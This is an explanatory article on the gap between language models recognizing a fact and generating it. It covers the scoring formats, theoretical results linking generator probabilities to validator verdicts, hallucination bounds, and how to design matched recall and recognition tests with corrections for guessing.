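# Gaps between recognizing and generating the same fact in language models

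## What it means to recognize a fact and to generate it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It can get a fact right in two ways. It can produce the answer itself, which is recall, or it can accept or choose the answer when shown it, which is recognition. A model may pick the right name from a list but fail to produce the same name in reply to an open question, and sometimes it produces the right name and then rejects it. Researchers call this mismatch a generator-validator gap or a generation-verification gap.

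*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. The first row of the table below gives the paper's open question about this fact. The other three rows put the same fact in other common forms, with wording made up for illustration.

| Form | Text the model receives | What the examiner reads off | Score from blind guessing |
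|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | The answer the model writes | Close to 0 |
| Yes/no | "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | "Yes" or "No" | 50%, if half the candidates are true |
| Multiple choice | The open question, then "A. Blur, B. Oasis, C. Pulp, D. The Stone Roses" | A letter | 25% |
| Option scoring | The open question alone | The probability of each of the four names as a continuation | 25% |

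### From next-token probabilities to an answer

In all four forms, the network turns the text so far into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The forms differ in the input text and in how the examiner uses the probabilities.

With the open question, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Under random sampling it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and a second try may end elsewhere. The probability of a whole answer *a*, with tokens a₁ to aₙ, after a question *x* is the product of the probabilities at each step, or in logarithms:

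log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) calls an open-ended question a generator query. A validator query shows the model a candidate answer and asks whether it is correct.

A grader then has to decide whether the written answer is correct. "Oasis" and "It was Oasis, I believe" should both pass, but an exact-match test would fail the longer one. Calderon and colleagues tell the model to respond only with the answer, sample eight answers per question, and have a second model grade them. They score each question as c/(c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i is the number of incorrect ones, excluding vague or evasive answers. The model passes a question if its score exceeds 0.5.

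The grading rule can create much of a gap by itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before medical fine-tuning but failed afterwards under exact-match grading. In 77.3% of these cases, the answer failed because of its format or length. When an answer has several parts, a single right-or-wrong mark would treat a nearly complete list like an invented one. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked models who wrote given academic papers, which had 3.7 authors on average. Theyscored each answer by dividing the number of names that appeared in only one of the two lists, the model's or the true one, by the number of distinct names across both.

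Scoring the model's answer to the yes/no question takes one run of the network. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of "Yes" and variants such as "yes" and "YES", then convert the total, *p*, to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are positive when yes is more likely than not. They report that most of the probability falls on the yes and no tokens, so the log-odds roughly measure the model's preference for yes over no.

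A lone "Yes" about Oasis is weak evidence, because a model that answers yes to everything scores 100% on a test in which every candidate is true. Li and colleagues guard against this by having the model produce wrong answers as well as right ones, so that a good validator must reject some of them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, subtract the accuracy a model would get by always giving the likelier verdict. If a share α of the candidates is false, that baseline is max(α, 1 − α), so with one false candidate in ten, a useful validator has to beat 90%. They add that the choice of false candidate matters, since "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

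In the multiple-choice form, the model sees all four names, and its answer is the letter it writes or gives the highest probability. The model must also match the band to its letter, which is a small separate skill. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found lettered questions less informative than option scoring for small models and increasingly competitive for larger ones. They also describe a hybrid that lists the options without letters and scores the full text of each.

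Option scoring, or the cloze form, uses the same four names but never shows them to the model as a list. The evaluator appends each name to the question in turn, computes log P(a | x), and counts the highest-scoring name as the model's choice. The order of the options therefore cannot matter, an advantage that *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. But each additional token lowers the score, so long answers score lower than short ones, and unusual phrases score lower than common ones whatever the question. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluation, gives the example of "Whirlpool bath" against "Bathtub". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes the method as conflating how likely a string is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language. To correct for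 these effects, evaluators divide the score by the answer's length or subtract log P(a), the log-probability of the answer without the question.

Such choices can decide the result. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, which differed only in their training text, under two set-ups. One used option scoring and the other used letters, though several other settings also differed. The second ranking was largely the reverse of the first. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) is an earlier warning about the same problem.

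Option scoring falls awkwardly between recall and recognition. The model receives only the open question, without the options, and the examiner then compares the probabilities it gives to the four listed names. Suppose that each band's name is a single token and that after the open question a model gives the Smiths a probability of 0.30, Oasis 0.12, the Stone Roses 0.05, and Blur and Pulp 0.02 each, with the rest spread over other continuations. From these same probabilities, greedy decoding produces the Smiths, which is wrong, while option scoring correctly picks Oasis, which holds 0.12 of the 0.21 on the list, or 57%. If the test's writer had listed the Smiths in place of Pulp, the model would have failed under option scoring too.

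Different chance levels also make raw percentages hard to compare. A common remedy, which Qian and colleagues include among their options, rescales a score *y* against the chance level *b* as (y − b)/(1 − b), with anything below chance set to zero. A score of 70% becomes 0.60 on four-option questions and 0.40 on balanced yes/no questions, while for open questions it stays near 0.70. (Chance is not quite zero even there, since a question about a year or a first name leaves room for lucky hits.)

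The correction works on averages and cannot identify which facts a model guessed. If a model knows none of 1,000 facts, choosing randomly among four options will still yield about 250 right answers, and nearly all of them will look like facts that the model recognizes but cannot recall. Asking each question several times removes most of this noise, because a model that guessed afresh on each of eight tries would get more than half of them right less than 3% of the time. Repetition does not help when the model makes the same guess every time.

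### Four outcomes for one fact

A fact that an examiner has asked in both forms falls into one of four cells.

| | Accepts or chooses Oasis | Rejects or passes over Oasis |
|---|---|---|
| **Produces Oasis** | Both right | Generation-only |
| **Produces another name, or none** | Recognition-only | Both wrong |

The gap between recognizing and generating includes facts that a model recognizes but does not generate, and facts that it generates but does not recognize. The first kind gets most of the attention because it suggests that a model contains more information than its answers show. The second kind is stranger, since one would expect a model to accept an answer it has just produced. Li and colleagues open with an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, then answered "False" to the statement that 7 + 8 = 15.

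A model's two answers can agree and both be wrong, as when it produces the Smiths and then confirms the Smiths. A score for generator-validator consistency (how often a model's verdict agrees with its own answer) therefore does not measure how many facts fall in any one cell.

A model's average scores for generation and recognition don't show how many facts it gets right on only one of the two tasks. If it can generate 60 out of 100 facts and recognize 70, there may be 10 facts it can only recognize and none it can only generate, or 30 it can only recognize and 20 it can only generate. The averages differ by ten points in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the results fact by fact.

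### Facts, computations and taste

Many things are easier to judge than to make. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic versions of this gap, which writers on language models often treat as one.

The computational gap, familiar from mathematics and computer science, is between checking an answer and finding one. Checking a proof line by line is usually easier than finding it, and a filled-in sudoku takes a minute to check. It is an open question, known as P versus NP, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, though few people expect so. Aesthetic gaps are between recognizing good work and producing it. A reader can see that a sonnet is good without being able to write one, and models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without matching it. Measurements of aesthetic gaps are themselves uncertain,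 because there is no agreed answer to grade against.

One can test a proposed factorization by multiplying, but one cannot work out where the band Oasis first played from its name. Checking the answer from memory requires the same association between band and club as producing it. A gap between recognizing and generating facts therefore needs a different explanation from the one for proofs. Davidson and colleagues point to the form of the task, since a verdict is a choice among very few tokens, while an answer is a sequence drawn from the whole vocabulary, with a chance of error at each step. They also note that psychologists have long distinguished recall from recognition in people. Facts are also practical for research because an experimenter can invent one, control exactly which training sentences contain it, and grade the answers objectively.

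Published averages often mix the three. The six tasks used by Li and colleagues include trivia questions, arithmetic, and rewriting sentences to make them funnier, so their overall score is a poor measure of how models handle facts. A question that looks factual can also require computation if the model has to combine several facts to answer it, so Calderon and colleagues, like Davidson and colleagues, use only facts that take a single step.

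### Three readings of a recognition-only result

Suppose that a model chooses Oasis from the list but cannot produce it when asked an open question. The model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it from that question. Calderon and colleagues describe this as lost keys, as opposed to empty shelves. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it learned from, such as the Wikipedia passage leading up to the answer. By this test, the strongest models in their study have encoded most of the facts they fail to recall. Chen and colleagues interpret their fine-tuning results in a similar way, and Zhong and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models fail to name who wrote little-cited papers. If they are right, a better cue should help the model produce the answer.

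The model may instead hold the association too weakly for the right answer to win. In the open question, Oasis competes with everything the model might write, while in the list it competes with only three names. In the worked example above, a probability of 0.12 was enough for the list but too low for the open question. Rodriguez and colleagues show that even a firmly held answer can lose in this way. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same event, and a good validator accepts both, but a generator will mostly produce the common one. In the Boardwalk example the competing answers are wrong, but the competition works the same way. If the association is weak, the right answer should appear occasionally in repeated samples, and more often as the fact appears more often in training. Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to verify a new fact before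 they can generate it, which fits an association that strengthens gradually.

The third interpretation is that the model guessed from the options. If Suede replaces the Stone Roses, Oasis becomes the only Manchester band on the list. A model that has learned that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, but nothing about any band's first gig, will then choose Oasis on all eight tries. The test would count this as recognizing the fact, although the model only eliminated three bands from other cities. If this interpretation is right, accuracy should depend on the distractors (the wrong options) and fall sharply when they are all from Manchester too.

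The three readings are sometimes hard to tell apart. A low probability for Oasis after the open question could also mean that the model has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it. The encoding test of Calderon and colleagues does not resolve this by itself, because a long passage about the band could either raise a weak association above competing answers or make a strong one retrievable. All three readings may also hold within one model for different facts, and a single percentage of recognition-only answers would then combine them in unknown proportions.

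## Why the two abilities can differ in theory

Suppose someone asks a language model which city two countries signed a treaty in. The model gives a wrong city a probability of 0.30 and the right city 0.22. It gives three other wrong cities 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and divides the remaining 0.42 evenly among 96 more. Each city's name is a single token.

Greedy decoding produces the city at 0.30, so the model fails the open question. If the model instead chooses from a list of the right city and the cities at 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it answers correctly, assuming it picks the listed city that had the highest probability after the open question. The right city holds 79% of the probability on that list. Adding the city at 0.30 cuts that share to 38% and makes the model fail, as listing the Smiths did in the Boardwalk example.

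The probabilities are the same in all three tests, so a model can recognize a fact it fails to recall without having a second store of knowledge that it can use only when given a list. A model that picks from lists in this way should also choose every answer it recalls. If it recalls a fact but gets it wrong in a multiple-choice test, there must be another explanation, such as a failure to match the answer to its letter, or a list that changes the model's probabilities.

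Whether the model counts as recalling the city also depends on how the examiner scores sampled answers. If the examiner draws eight random answers, the right city has an 86% chance of appearing at least once, but less than a 2% chance of appearing more than four times. The model would therefore usually pass a test that requires only one correct answer, but almost never pass one that requires a majority.

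Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so it can miss the most likely answer when names are longer than one token. Suppose a model gives Los Angeles a probability of 0.40, and San Diego, San Francisco and San Jose 0.20 each. The first token "San" then has a probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding writes "San" and completes it as one of the three less likely cities. Option scoring compares whole names and picks Los Angeles.

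### How a generator's probability relates to a verdict

A yes/no question shows only one candidate answer, so the model has no list of rivals to compare it with. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes that in a consistent model, the more probable an answer is after the open question, the higher the log-odds of "Yes" should be when the model is asked to confirm it. The paper reports mismatches in both directions in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model prefers "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but after "A poodle is a kind of" it gives "mammal" an unusually low probability compared with other pairs it accepts. Conversely, "fruit" is its most probable next token after "Olives are a kind of", yet it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

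The two scores in the poodle case may be consistent. A poodle is also a dog, a pet and an animal, so the probability is split between "mammal" and these other answers. Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) revise the earlier assumption for this reason and work out how the two scores should relate in an idealized agent whose answers and verdicts come from the same beliefs.

The agent faces a question and a finite set of possible answers. A validity vector **v** labels every possible answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. For the question "What's an example of a noble gas?", the true vector has a 1 for each of the seven noble gases, in every way of writing its name ("Helium" and "He"), and a 0 for everything else. The agent does not know for certain which vector is true, so it gives each one a probability p(**v**). Its verdict on an answer y is the total probability of the vectors that mark y as right:

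p_V(y) = Σ p(**v**), summed over the vectors that mark y as right

To generate an answer, the agent also needs a rule for choosing among the right ones. Let π(y | **v**) be the probability that it says y on the assumption that **v** is true. Rodriguez and colleagues place one restriction on this rule, the support constraint: π(y | **v**) is zero whenever **v** marks y as wrong, so the agent never says what it believes incorrect. They take the idea from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, a norm of conversation, and use it as a condition of consistency. The probability of generating y is then a mixture over the vectors:

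p_G(y) = Σ p(**v**) · π(y | **v**), summed over all vectors

Vectors that mark y as wrong add nothing to this sum, so it factors:

p_G(y) = p_V(y) × (average of π(y | **v**) over the vectors that mark y as right)

The probability that the agent generates an answer, p_G(y), is the probability it assigns to that answer being right, p_V(y), multiplied by the average probability that it would choose the answer if it were right. Since that average is at most 1, p_G(y) can never exceed p_V(y). A consistent agent may therefore rarely generate an answer that it firmly accepts, but it cannot often generate one that it firmly rejects. With the noble gases, p_V can be close to 1 for all seven while p_G averages at most 1/7. ChatGPT breaks this rule when it answers "15" and then judges that answer "False", assuming that it generated "15" with a probability near 1.

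A consistent agent can still write an answer and then reject it. If a question has one right answer with one wording, and the agent always answers, the average in the equation is 1 and p_G equals p_V. An agent with the probabilities in the treaty example would write the city it considers 30% likely to be correct, because that is its best guess. If asked whether that city is correct, it would reply "No" because it considers the city 70% likely to be wrong. The support constraint permits this because it applies separately under each vector, and the agent has not settled on a single vector.

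For the same kind of question, an agent that says "Yes" because p_V is above one half also has p_G above one half, so greedy decoding must produce the answer. Competition from other answers can therefore explain why a model picks an answer from a list without being able to recall it, but not why it confidently says "Yes" to a single candidate that it fails to produce. A model that does this is inconsistent by the standard of Rodriguez and colleagues. The model may say "Yes" too readily, or the candidate's name may cue an association that the open question does not.

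### Correcting for how common an answer is

To separate how likely an answer is to be right from how common its wording is, Rodriguez and colleagues imagine asking the agent for a wrong answer. A rule π′(y | **v**), which is zero whenever **v** marks y as right, governs its choice, and p_G′(y) is the resulting probability of saying y. This probability factors in the same way:

p_G′(y) = (1 − p_V(y)) × (average of π′(y | **v**) over the vectors that mark y as wrong)

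Dividing the equation for p_G by the one for p_G′ and rearranging gives their Theorem 1, which holds whenever p_V(y) lies strictly between 0 and 1:

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = [p_G(y) / p_G′(y)] × r(y)

The left side is the validator's odds that y is right. The fraction on the right compares how likely the agent is to say y when asked for a right answer and when asked for a wrong one. A common phrase is likely in both cases, which cancels much of its advantage. The residual r(y) is the average of π′ from the equation for p_G′, divided by the average of π from the equation for p_G.

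Suppose an agent is asked what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, and it considers two vectors that mark which answers are right. The first has a probability of 0.95 and marks both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as right. The second has a probability of 0.05 and marks only "angina" as right. When asked for a right answer under the first vector, the agent says "heart attack" 98% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 2% of the time. When asked for a wrong answer, it says "angina" 10% of the time under the first vector, and under the second it says "heart attack" 9.8% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 0.2% of the time. In both cases, it gives unrelated wrong answers the other 90% of the time.

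| Answer | p_V | p_G | p_G′ | p_G / p_G′ | Validator's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.0049 | 190 | 19 |
| Myocardial infarction | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.0001 | 190 | 19 |
| Angina | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0950 | 0.53 | 0.053 |

"Myocardial infarction" has a lower raw probability than "angina", so option scoring would choose angina if those were the only options. The ratio is equal for both correct names and much lower for angina. Here r is 0.1 for all three answers, so the ratio overstates the odds tenfold but ranks the answers correctly.

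Rodriguez and colleagues take r as 1, assuming that π and π′ both reflect how common a phrase is, and that this does not depend on whether the phrase is right. As the table shows, a correct ranking requires only that r be about the same for every answer. Even this condition can fail if the agent favors different phrases when asked for a wrong answer. Suppose that it then avoids technical terms, and says "myocardial infarction" a tenth as often as before. Then r for that name falls to 0.01 and its ratio rises to 1,900, ten times the ratio for "heart attack", although the agent gives both names the same verdict.

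The correction works badly for questions with a single right answer that can be worded only one way. For these questions, p_G already equals p_V, so there is no frequency effect to remove. Dividing by p_G′ would then lower the scores of famous cities merely because they often come up as wrong answers. Many factual questions are of this type, whereas the three tasks that Rodriguez and colleagues tested (following writing instructions, programming, and naming members of a category) all allow many right answers. Rodriguez and colleagues also concede that r is intractable to estimate even in fairly simple cases.

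The theorem is applied to a real model with three prompts, which ask for a right answer, a wrong answer, and a verdict. The model's replies to these prompts may not reflect a consistent set of beliefs, and developers rarely train models to give wrong answers on request. A simpler version of the correction replaces p_G′(y) with the probability of y without a preceding question, as some evaluators already do when scoring answer options.

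Both versions of the correction help even without further training. On the category task, Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often a correct answer outscored an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. For Gemma-2-9b-it, this rose from 66.9% with the raw score to 81.2% with the wrong-answer prompt and 77.7% with the lower-compute version. The correlation between the generator's score and the validator's log-odds rose from 0.32 to 0.48 and 0.50 respectively. On the programming task, which used a larger model, both corrections improved the ranking of answers, but the lower-compute one reduced the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22. Frequency therefore accounts for part of the measured gap, and training on the corrected score closes more of it, but with a correlation of 0.5 the two scores still disagree considerably. Some of that disagreement may come from r varying between answers, and some from real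 inconsistency in the models.

### Turning a generator into a judge

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) relate generating to judging with a reduction, a proof that turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. They show how to turn any generator into a judge of whether an output is valid, and that a generator with few errors would yield a judge with few errors. The generator must therefore make errors where judging is hard.

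They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The model is a base model, one that has learned to predict text but has not yet had further training as an assistant. Its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E. The judge then takes an exam in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. It accepts an item if the model's probability for that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of the exam that it gets wrong is err_iiv, named after the question "Is it valid?". The result is:

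err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

For a model that answers prompts, V_c and E_c are the valid and erroneous responses to a prompt c, the cut-off becomes 1/min|E_c|, and the bound becomes:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses above the cut-off and the total the training distribution gives to the same responses.

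The proof treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. In the version without prompts, each error that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The valid texts that the judge rejects are all at or below the cut-off, so the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model must give texts in this range nearly the same total probability as the training distribution does, with a discrepancy of δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, and the rest has to fall on errors.

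A birthday that never appears in the training text shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the model has to name a date, so there is one valid answer and 364 errors. Without any information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and gets half the exam wrong. Since no date is above the cut-off, δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

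In this example, neither ability is better than chance. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to collections of arbitrary facts. They predict an error rate at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. They use that share to estimate how often a new question will concern a fact missing from the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Missing facts lower both recall and recognition, so they can add to the recognition-only cell only through lucky guesses.

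The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise multiplying all the probabilities above the cut-off by a single factor and renormalizing would lower the training loss. Later training can make δ larger. The 2026 version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*), applies the claim that generating is harder than judging only to calibrated models. It adds that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated, since they should not hallucinate. The bound may therefore be of little use for the assistants most people use.

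The proof is also hard to apply to yes/no tests because its judge is a rule that an outside observer applies to the generator's own probabilities. A prompted validator responds to a new text that contains the candidate answer, and the proof does not connect its probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to the probabilities the model gave the answers themselves. If ChatGPT gave "15" a high probability as the sum of 7 and 8, the judge in the proof would have accepted it, but the prompted model rejected it. A prompted validator could also outperform that judge.

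Davidson and colleagues give another reason to expect prompted validators to do well. In statistical learning theory, learning the boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning the full distribution of inputs and outputs. The comparison with language models is loose, because the models in their experiments learned each new fact from ordinary sentences, without any true/false examples of it that would have trained them directly on the boundary between right and wrong answers.

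### What the theory predicts

The gap between recall and multiple-choice recognition should grow with the number of plausible wrong answers. As a rough model, suppose each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of outranking the right one, and a test lists three of them. The right answer outranks all three 73% of the time, however many other plausible wrong answers exist. Recall requires it to outrank every plausible wrong answer, which happens 73% of the time if there are three, 35% if there are ten, and 12% if there are twenty.

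Kalai and colleagues prove a related result for questions with exactly one right answer among C possible responses. For some cut-off on the judge, the generator's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the judge's. This result needs no assumption about calibration. The multiplier is 1 with two responses and 1.5 with four, and it approaches 2 as the number grows. It equals the ratio of the error rates that blind guessing would produce, which are 1 − 1/C for the generator and ½ for the judge. After correction for guessing, the theorem therefore guarantees only that a judge with the right cut-off does at least as well as the generator.

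Rare wordings should widen the gap between a generator's score and a yes/no verdict, because they lower p_G without changing p_V. Rodriguez and colleagues used this effect in their programming test by writing the variable names of correct solutions in capital letters, which keeps a program correct but makes its text less likely. For facts, adding up the probabilities of all the correct wordings should shrink the effect, and it should be small for names that people write in only one way.

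The choice of wrong candidates should matter even more. In the treaty example there are 100 wrong cities, so the judge in the proof uses a cut-off of 0.01. It accepts the right city, but also the wrong cities at 0.30, 0.03 and 0.02. On an exam that is half right answers and half wrong cities picked at random, it scores 98.5%. If the wrong half comes from the model's own samples instead, the city at 0.30 makes up 38% of that half, and the judge's score drops to 78%. If the judge assesses every sample from the model, it scores 65%, while a judge that always said "No" would score 78%.

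No cut-off on the generator's probabilities can accept the right city at 0.22 and reject the wrong one at 0.30. If the model's yes/no answers reliably accept the right city and reject the wrong one, and the two names are about equally common, those answers must use information that did not show in its probabilities after the open question. A test whose candidates include the wrong answers the model rates most probable can therefore detect this information, while a test with an ordinary list of distractors cannot.

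## How to test the same fact in both forms

A model may score 85% on a multiple-choice benchmark and 45% on a benchmark of open questions without having a gap on any single fact. The benchmarks test different facts, and the first may cover better-known people and places. Its score also includes lucky guesses. Even if both sets of facts were equally well known, the scores would not show whether the model can produce the answers it chose, because the open questions are about other facts.

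Matched items are pairs of questions that test the same fact, one by recognition and one by generation. Using them keeps differences in difficulty between facts from skewing the comparison, and shows which facts the model gets right in only one form.

### Writing the two questions

The examiner starts with one fact and first writes an open question that has exactly one right answer. If the question has several, the model may give a right answer that the grader does not expect and be marked wrong. It may then choose the expected answer from a list where no other option is right. The model would then appear to recognize the fact without being able to generate it, when the real problem was a badly written question.

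Calderon and colleagues give the example of the film *There's Still Tomorrow*, which premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" could have many answers, so the question also needs to name the director, Paola Cortellesi. They had a model answer each question using Google Search, and discarded the fact if the reply gave several answers or asked for clarification. These and other checks reduced 5,000 candidate facts to 2,150.

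An examiner who starts from existing multiple-choice questions can use the cover test, which a question passes if someone can answer it with the options covered. "Which of these bands came from Manchester?" fails because the answer depends on which bands are listed. Van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023) applied the test in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* when they turned exam questions for Dutch medical students into open ones.

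The distractors must be wrong but plausible. Calderon and colleagues match them to the answer by type and theme. One of their questions is which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The answer is Bobby Paterson, and the distractors include James Grant and Stuart Kerr. Both distractors fit the theme, but a model that has learned they were in Friends Again can rule them out without having learned who the bassist was.

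Shuffling the options between tries keeps a model's preference for one letter from being mistaken for knowledge. Calderon and colleagues ask each multiple-choice question eight times and put the right answer in each of the four positions twice. A model that always answers "B" therefore gets only two of the eight right.

Each form also needs its own conversation, because the multiple-choice options include the answer to the open question. In one of the two courses that van Wijk and colleagues studied, students who took the open questions first averaged 57.0% on them, while students who had already seen the multiple-choice versions averaged 72.3%. Separate conversations prevent this effect in a model whose weights stay fixed, because it carries nothing over from one to the next.

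### Testing the two off-diagonal cells

After grading the answers, the examiner records whether the model passed each form and counts the facts in each cell. Here is an invented result for 100 facts:

| | Chosen from four options | Not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Generated** | 66 | 4 |
| **Not generated** | 20 | 10 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results, checks whether chance could explain the difference between the 20 and the 4. It leaves out the 76 facts with the same result in both forms. If neither form were easier, each of the other 24 facts would be equally likely to fall in either off-diagonal cell. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would then have a probability of about 0.0015. For larger counts *b* and *c*, the usual shortcut is to calculate (b − c)²/(b + c), which is 10.7 here, and compare it with 3.84, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level.

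The test can distinguish between results with the same averages. In the earlier example of a model that generates 60 facts and recognizes 70, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 0 has a probability of 0.002. For 30 to 20, the probability is 0.20, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The two forms can disagree on many facts even when the probability is high. With 25 facts in each cell, the test finds no difference, although half the facts have different results in the two forms.

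Guessing is a bigger problem. If the model neither recalls nor recognizes 30 of the facts, lucky guesses could easily produce a split of 8 to 0 in favor of multiple choice, which gives a p-value of 0.008 under McNemar's test. The result would correctly show that multiple choice is easier, but only because of the guesses.

### Correcting for guessing

In the table above, the model fails to generate 30 facts but chooses the right answer for 20 of them. Guessing on all 30 would give 7.5 right answers on average, and 20 or more only about two times in a million, so the model must be doing better than guessing.

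Subtracting 7.5 from 20 would remove too much, because the model doesn't need to guess on the facts it recognizes. If it recognizes R of the 30 and guesses on the rest, it should get R + (30 − R)/4 right. Setting this equal to 20 gives:

R = (20 − 7.5) / (1 − ¼) = 16.7

The 10 wrong choices give the same estimate. Three-quarters of guesses fail, so 10 failures imply about 13.3 guesses, of which 3.3 were lucky. That leaves about 16.7 of the 30 facts that the model recognized without guessing. With so few facts the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 10 to 22.

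Lucky guesses also hide some facts the model can generate but not recognize. The model failed to choose 4 of the 70 answers it generated, which implies that it guessed on about 5.3 of them and got about 1.3 right by chance.

| | Counted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Generated and recognized | 66 | 64.7 |
| Generation-only | 4 | 5.3 |
| Recognition-only | 20 | 16.7 |
| Neither | 10 | 13.3 |

The correction assumes that the model always chooses correctly when it recognizes a fact, and otherwise picks each of the four options equally often. The 16.7 figure would be too high if the model can rule out some options, because it would then guess right more than one time in four, and too low if a tempting wrong option makes it guess right less often than that. The correction also assumes that the model always picks an option and that the grader marked the open answers correctly.

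### Choosing harder distractors

Distractors can be made harder in several ways, which leaves less room for elimination. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, first took distractors from the answers to other questions in the same language, then replaced them with the answers spelled most like the right one. Accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 85.0%. Similar spelling is a weak kind of difficulty, because a name can look like the right answer without being a plausible one. Their prompts also included a passage containing the answer, so these figures reflect reading as well as memory.

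A multiple-choice test is more demanding when the wrong options are the model's own mistakes. The examiner asks the open question several times, collects the wrong answers, checks that they are wrong, and offers the most frequent ones alongside the right answer. If a model answers "the Smiths" to the Boardwalk question, the Smiths go on the list. If the model then consistently chooses Oasis over the answer it gave to the open question, the short list cannot be the only reason for its success.

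Under this control, a model that sticks to its mistake chooses the right answer less often than a random guesser would. If it got 5 of the 30 right, the correction would give −3.3 recognized facts, a sign that the correction's assumptions have failed. A model that always recalls a fact produces no wrong answers to use as distractors. Substituting easier ones for those facts would make the two rows of the table hard to compare, so the examiner could fill the gaps with other models' mistakes. Because each model gets a different list, own-error scores are a poor way to rank models. The examiner could report results with both ordinary and own-error distractors.

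### Scoring choices and verdicts

A matched test with option scoring compares the model's best answer overall with its best answer among four. It can show that the model ranked the right answer above three others, but not that including the answer in the prompt helped, because the prompt doesn't list the options. With letter scoring, a model that matches answers to the wrong letters will fail on facts it can generate, which inflates the generation-only cell. The examiner can check for this by stating the answer in the prompt and seeing whether the model picks the right letter.

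Wen and colleagues also tried a form in which the model sees a list of options and writes out its answer. Accuracy was 46.9% without a list, 75.8% with the full list, 42.2% with only the distractors, and 32.1% with unrelated answers. The full list therefore helped by supplying the right answer, not merely by showing what kind of answer to give.

With yes/no questions, the success rate of a guess depends on how readily the model says yes. For each of the 30 facts the model failed to generate, the examiner can ask about one true candidate and one false one. If the model accepts 24 of the true candidates but also 15 of the false ones, many of the 24 correct answers may reflect a tendency to say yes rather than recognition.

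Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true candidates the model accepts and the share of false candidates it rejects. Here it is the average of 80% and 50%, or 65%. A model that always says yes scores 50%, whatever the mix of true and false candidates. One can estimate how many facts the model recognizes by assuming that it judges both candidates correctly for those facts and, for the rest, accepts true and false candidates equally often. The estimate is then the 24 true candidates it accepts minus the 15 false ones it accepts, or 9 facts. Both counts should come from the same 30 facts, because the model may say yes more or less readily about facts it can recall.

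### Repeated samples and grading

Whether a fact counts as recognition-only can depend on how many correct tries are required to pass. A model might answer correctly on 40% of tries at the open question and 60% of tries at the multiple-choice version. If passing each form requires at least five correct answers in eight tries, the fact will count as recognition-only about half the time. If one correct answer is enough, the model will pass both forms 98% of the time, and if all eight must be correct, it will fail both 98% of the time. The one-answer rule is also useless for multiple choice, since random guessing among four options would pass 90% of the time.

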